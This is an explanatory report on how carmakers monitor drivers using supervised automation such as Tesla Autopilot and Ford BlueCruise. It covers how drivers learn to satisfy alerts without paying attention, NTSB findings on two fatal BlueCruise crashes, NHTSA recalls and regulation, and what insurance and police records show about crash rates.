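Driver monitoring gets drivers to respond to alerts, usually within seconds. It is much worse at keeping them attentive between alerts, because drivers learn what the sensors measure and how long they can look away. Insurance and police records also contain little evidence that supervised automation prevents crashes beyond those that automatic braking prevents.

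### What the sensors measure

No sensor can measure attention directly, so carmakers monitor the driver's hands and eyes instead. A torque sensor in the steering detects the small turning force of a hand on the wheel, but this is a crude test of attention. A driver who is watching the road may get a warning for holding the wheel too lightly, while one who is reading a message with a hand on the wheel may not.

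A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's report on two crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise, Ford's supervised automation, describes a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software sorts each look into a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive.

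Gaze doesn't show what the driver is thinking about. In the Swedish test-track experiment, drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. Ford didn't design its camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature detects drowsiness from variations in steering, so it works only while the driver is steering, when they have the most to keep them awake.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that a member of Congress had asked NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. Reports of sleeping drivers don't show how common sleeping is, but 1% of respondents in the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues admitted to it.

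### From a silent icon to a lockout

When the sensors suggest that a driver has stopped paying attention, the car issues multimodal reminders, which grow stronger and engage more senses if the driver doesn't respond. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, explain that carmakers often start gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking hard. The table compares two systems with the standard IIHS uses in its ratings.

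| | First alert | If the driver doesn't respond | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, 2020 Model 3 (steering sensor) | Icon, text and flashing light, no sound | One tone after 13 seconds on average, then two tones | Continuous tone, slowdown, no Autopilot for the rest of the trip |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2022 Mach-E (camera) | Message after 5 seconds of looking away, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instruments | Chime after 3 more seconds if there was none, then continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel | Braking to 10 km/h or to a stop |
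| IIHS standard | Signals to two senses within 10 seconds | A third sense or a slowdown within 20 seconds | Slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help, no automation for the rest of the trip |

When IIHS first applied that standard, it rated one of 14 systems "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor" (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The best, Lexus Teammate, gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems didn't alert the driver through two senses within the first 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action even if the driver ignored every warning.

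The ratings also cover things unrelated to attention, such as whether the automation works with seat belts unfastened. Ford's systems met every requirement for reminders and nearly every one for monitoring, but the Mustang Mach-E still rated poor overall. More importantly, IIHS engineers acted as the inattentive drivers, so the tests show how a car responds to inattention but not whether its responses make ordinary owners more attentive.

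### What drivers learn from the reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people new to supervised automation, who borrowed Tesla Model 3s and were filmed for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering sensor. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers got 3,858 reminders, or about one every three minutes at 65 mph. They responded to 98% of them before the first sound.

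| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Escalated reminders fell by 64%, but the video suggests that drivers had not become more attentive. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share of time spent looking at neither the road nor the car's display rose by nine points. Drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner once a reminder had stopped. They had learned to respond to the reminder and go back to what they were doing, which a carmaker that counted only escalated reminders might mistake for greater attention.

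The design probably encouraged this. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so the request must often have seemed pointless. The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the central display where it appeared, which a sound would not have required. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a reminder and 56% during it.

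The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts may mostly reflect a change in that driver's behaviour. The researchers coded behaviour only around reminders, so the percentages don't describe whole trips, and about a third of the first-stage reminders lacked usable gaze data.

In a second study, reported in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving manually. The last group, whose cars had updated reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the automation. That doesn't prove that the update failed, because the researchers had also begun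 recruiting people who drove more on motorways.

Mueller concludes that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, so better ones could produce better behaviour. If drivers learn to satisfy whatever the car measures, designers should measure something closer to attention. A camera is the obvious choice, although some drivers deliberately defeat monitoring of either kind.

### Two crashes with a camera watching

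In February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The NTSB recovered the record of the Ford driver's gaze for the last five seconds before the crash, when he was apparently following directions to a charging station. He looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, alternating with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

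The monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count. As in the earlier example of three hypothetical drivers, the pattern of glances can matter more than any single glance.

A stricter rule might not have saved the Honda's driver. Under the 2026 protocol of Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, a car must detect any look away of more than three seconds, and repeated looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But that total includes a long look that ended in an alert 29 seconds before the crash, so most of that look must have come before the 30-second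 period. If the driver then watched the road for two seconds, the count would have reset, and the 10-second limit might have produced a new alert only in the last few seconds, or not at all.

He had also received an ordinary alert eight seconds before the crash, when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. A car at that speed can stop in about 70 metres once the driver brakes. Another car between them swerved away at the last moment, so it may have hidden the Honda when the alert sounded. But within a few seconds of the alert, he was looking at the screen again. Stricter detection would help only if drivers kept watching the road after an alert.

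A week later, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in roadworks in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, and killed both drivers. The Ford was doing 72 mph where the limit was 45. The NTSB blamed impairment by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The camera system had recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators who tested a similar car found that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object between the driver's eyes and the road.

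KTVZ reported that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This defence is weaker than it sounds because the NTSB criticised the system's design. Above 65 mph, for example, the adaptive cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid braking hard for signs and bridges. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this limit, so even a careful reader could have expected the car to brake for the Honda. The NTSB recommended that Ford make the system detect repeated short glances away from the road and alert drivers sooner. Shepardson reported that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations and that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

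### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already pushed Tesla to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards. In December 2023, after meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled every model it had sold in the United States with any version of Autopilot to update the software. According to NHTSA, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot the following April. It had examined at least 13 fatal crashes, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. NHTSA concluded that in some circumstances the controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem.

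NHTSA had reasons to doubt that Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes a letter from NHTSA telling Tesla that updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes. NHTSA also tested cars before and after the update and, in one condition, found no difference in when the warnings began.

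The test result is more informative than the crash count. In a fleet of two million cars, some will crash whatever the software does, and 20 crashes mean little without the miles driven and the crash rate before the update. By January 2026, the update had reached 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is high for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

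### Inquiries into Full Self-Driving

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs when fog, glare or other conditions reduce visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and its opening document lists nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA suspects that the system doesn't detect when its view has deteriorated, and so doesn't warn the driver properly.

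Better driver monitoring would only partly solve this. An attentive driver may notice the fog but cannot tell how badly it affects the cameras, and a reliability display would not show this failure either.

NHTSA opened another inquiry in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency article, cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. A supervising driver has very little time to prevent this, because the car's behaviour may look normal until it fails to brake for the light, and by then it may be too close to stop.

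In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), the car was reportedly using a driver assistance system, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 it has opened for Teslas since 2016. Opening an investigation doesn't establish what happened, and the first reports of a crash can be wrong about whether the automation was on.

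The number of investigations is also a poor way to rank carmakers, because a carmaker can report only the crashes it learns about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving supervised automation, about 85% of the American total, according to the NTSB. Most came from data that the cars transmitted automatically. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called.

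### What regulators require

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, although the NTSB has asked for one since 2020. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the automation is on. Euro NCAP's protocol is voluntary, but a car needs a system that tracks the driver's eyes to earn a top rating. The protocol also requires cars to detect phone use.

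UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, is the international rule for approving supervised automation, which it calls "driver control assistance systems" (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). Governments are now considering a proposal to let cars operate without requiring hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Another proposal would let the car start manoeuvres itself on other roads, but would require stronger monitoring and warnings.

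A UN working party adopted a draft of the second proposal and sent it on for approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but objected that the rest of the proposal might bring these systems too close to automated driving. The Swedish experiment gives the hands-off proposal some support, since drivers with their hands on the wheel were no more likely to avoid the obstacle. Norway's separate concern is harder to answer, because drivers have less reason to believe they are needed when the car does more unprompted.

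China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for supervised automation in September 2025, with requirements for monitoring the driver's hands and gaze. Most new Chinese cars now have supervised automation, so such a rule could affect more drivers than any of the American investigations.

### Do these cars crash less?

A carmaker could reasonably reply that attention matters only if it prevents crashes. So what do crash records show?

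The best comparisons are between versions of the same model. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, studied insurance claims for the Nissan Rogue. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, according to CleanTechnica (2024). Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's supervised automation brought no further benefit. Edmunds reported that such claims were 13% lower for BMWs with emergency braking and 25% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding automatic steering made almost no difference.

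Insurance claims include many low-speed collisions in places where nobody would use the automation. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states to study rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, as IIHS explains. After accounting for other differences between the cars, such as better headlights, she did not find a lower crash rate for those with supervised automation, according to the NTSB.

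These studies have an important weakness, because they show which cars had the system but not whether it was on. If drivers used it for 30% of their motorway miles and it prevented 20% of the crashes that would otherwise happen in those miles, the car's total motorway crash rate would fall by only 6%. Researchers would need about 4,000 crashes in each group to detect this reliably, compared with about 300 if they could isolate the miles with the system on. They could miss an increase in crashes for the same reason. The cars were also early models, from 2013 to 2019, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

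Carmakers know when the automation is on. Tesla has repeatedly told the public that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). The letter calls the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. The letter is not a statistical study, but even an honest count of crashes could mislead. In this invented example, the automation is 20% worse than ordinary driving on every type of road.

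| | Motorway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles on motorways | Overall crashes per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automation on | 0.6 | 2.4 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Ordinary driving | 0.5 | 2.0 | 30% | 1.55 |

Overall, the automation appears to halve the crash rate only because people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Use of a system that also drives in cities is probably less concentrated on motorways, but drivers can still switch it off when the traffic looks difficult.

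The cars and drivers differ too. The average car on the road is older than a new Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking. Edmunds reported that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than those without. Comparing Teslas with the average car can therefore make a benefit of emergency braking look like a benefit of the automation. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that crash-avoidance features also reduced claims for more recent Mazdas.

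Some differences make the automation look worse. People may switch it on because they are too tired or drunk to drive well by hand, or can't see well enough to. Carscoops describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits her car with preventing a collision with a pedestrian. She may well be safer with the system than without it, but a driver who can't see the pedestrian can't supervise the car either, and her best option may be not to drive at night.

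A fair test would compare the same car models, all with emergency braking, on the same kinds of road and with similar drivers. It would also attribute a crash to the automation if the driver took over just before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule includes any crash within 30 seconds of the system being in use. Tesla and its competitors could make such a test possible by releasing miles driven and crashes by road type. Until they do, a low overall crash rate is poor evidence that their drivers supervise well enough.

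### Better monitoring or less to monitor?

Supporters of better monitoring can point out that the failures so far involved crude equipment. Autopilot's steering sensor couldn't detect where drivers looked, and Ford's camera system kept no record of a look away once the driver glanced up. A system that met Euro NCAP's standard would correct both faults, and it would be cheap because many cars already have the camera.

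Sceptics reply that even with a perfect camera, drivers would still have to monitor the automation, which people do badly. The NTSB also describes people as poorly suited to this task, and it found that the driver's inattention was part of the probable cause in all its investigations of supervised automation. Those investigations cover only crashes, so they can't show how often supervision fails. The vigilance experiments and the Swedish test-track results support the sceptics better.

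If the sceptics are right, it makes sense to rely less on the driver. In Philadelphia, the car could have kept its speed within the roadworks limit. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional, however, and let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. With the driver's hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph. The NTSB recommended that the speed control take account of what the system can handle, and that emergency braking always be on while BlueCruise is in use. Neither measure requires an attentive driver. Restricting the system to suitable roads is also sensible. Ford already did so for hands-free driving, but the San Antonio crash happened on one of those roads.

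Designers could also leave the driver more to do. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with a system that kept the car less precisely in its lane. A later generation of one carmaker's system, which steered for longer without interruption, led drivers to do considerably more side tasks. But customers pay for automation that feels smooth, and shared steering can't work in a car sold as hands-free.

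Without supervised automation, drivers would have nothing to supervise, but carmakers would need something else to sell. Conditional automation still relies on the driver to take over, and BMW found too few buyers for it. A driverless car needs nobody to supervise it or take over, but for now people can ride in one only as taxi passengers. A ban on supervised automation would therefore return most of its users to manual driving with automatic braking. The Nissan and BMW evidence suggests they would crash about as often as they do now.
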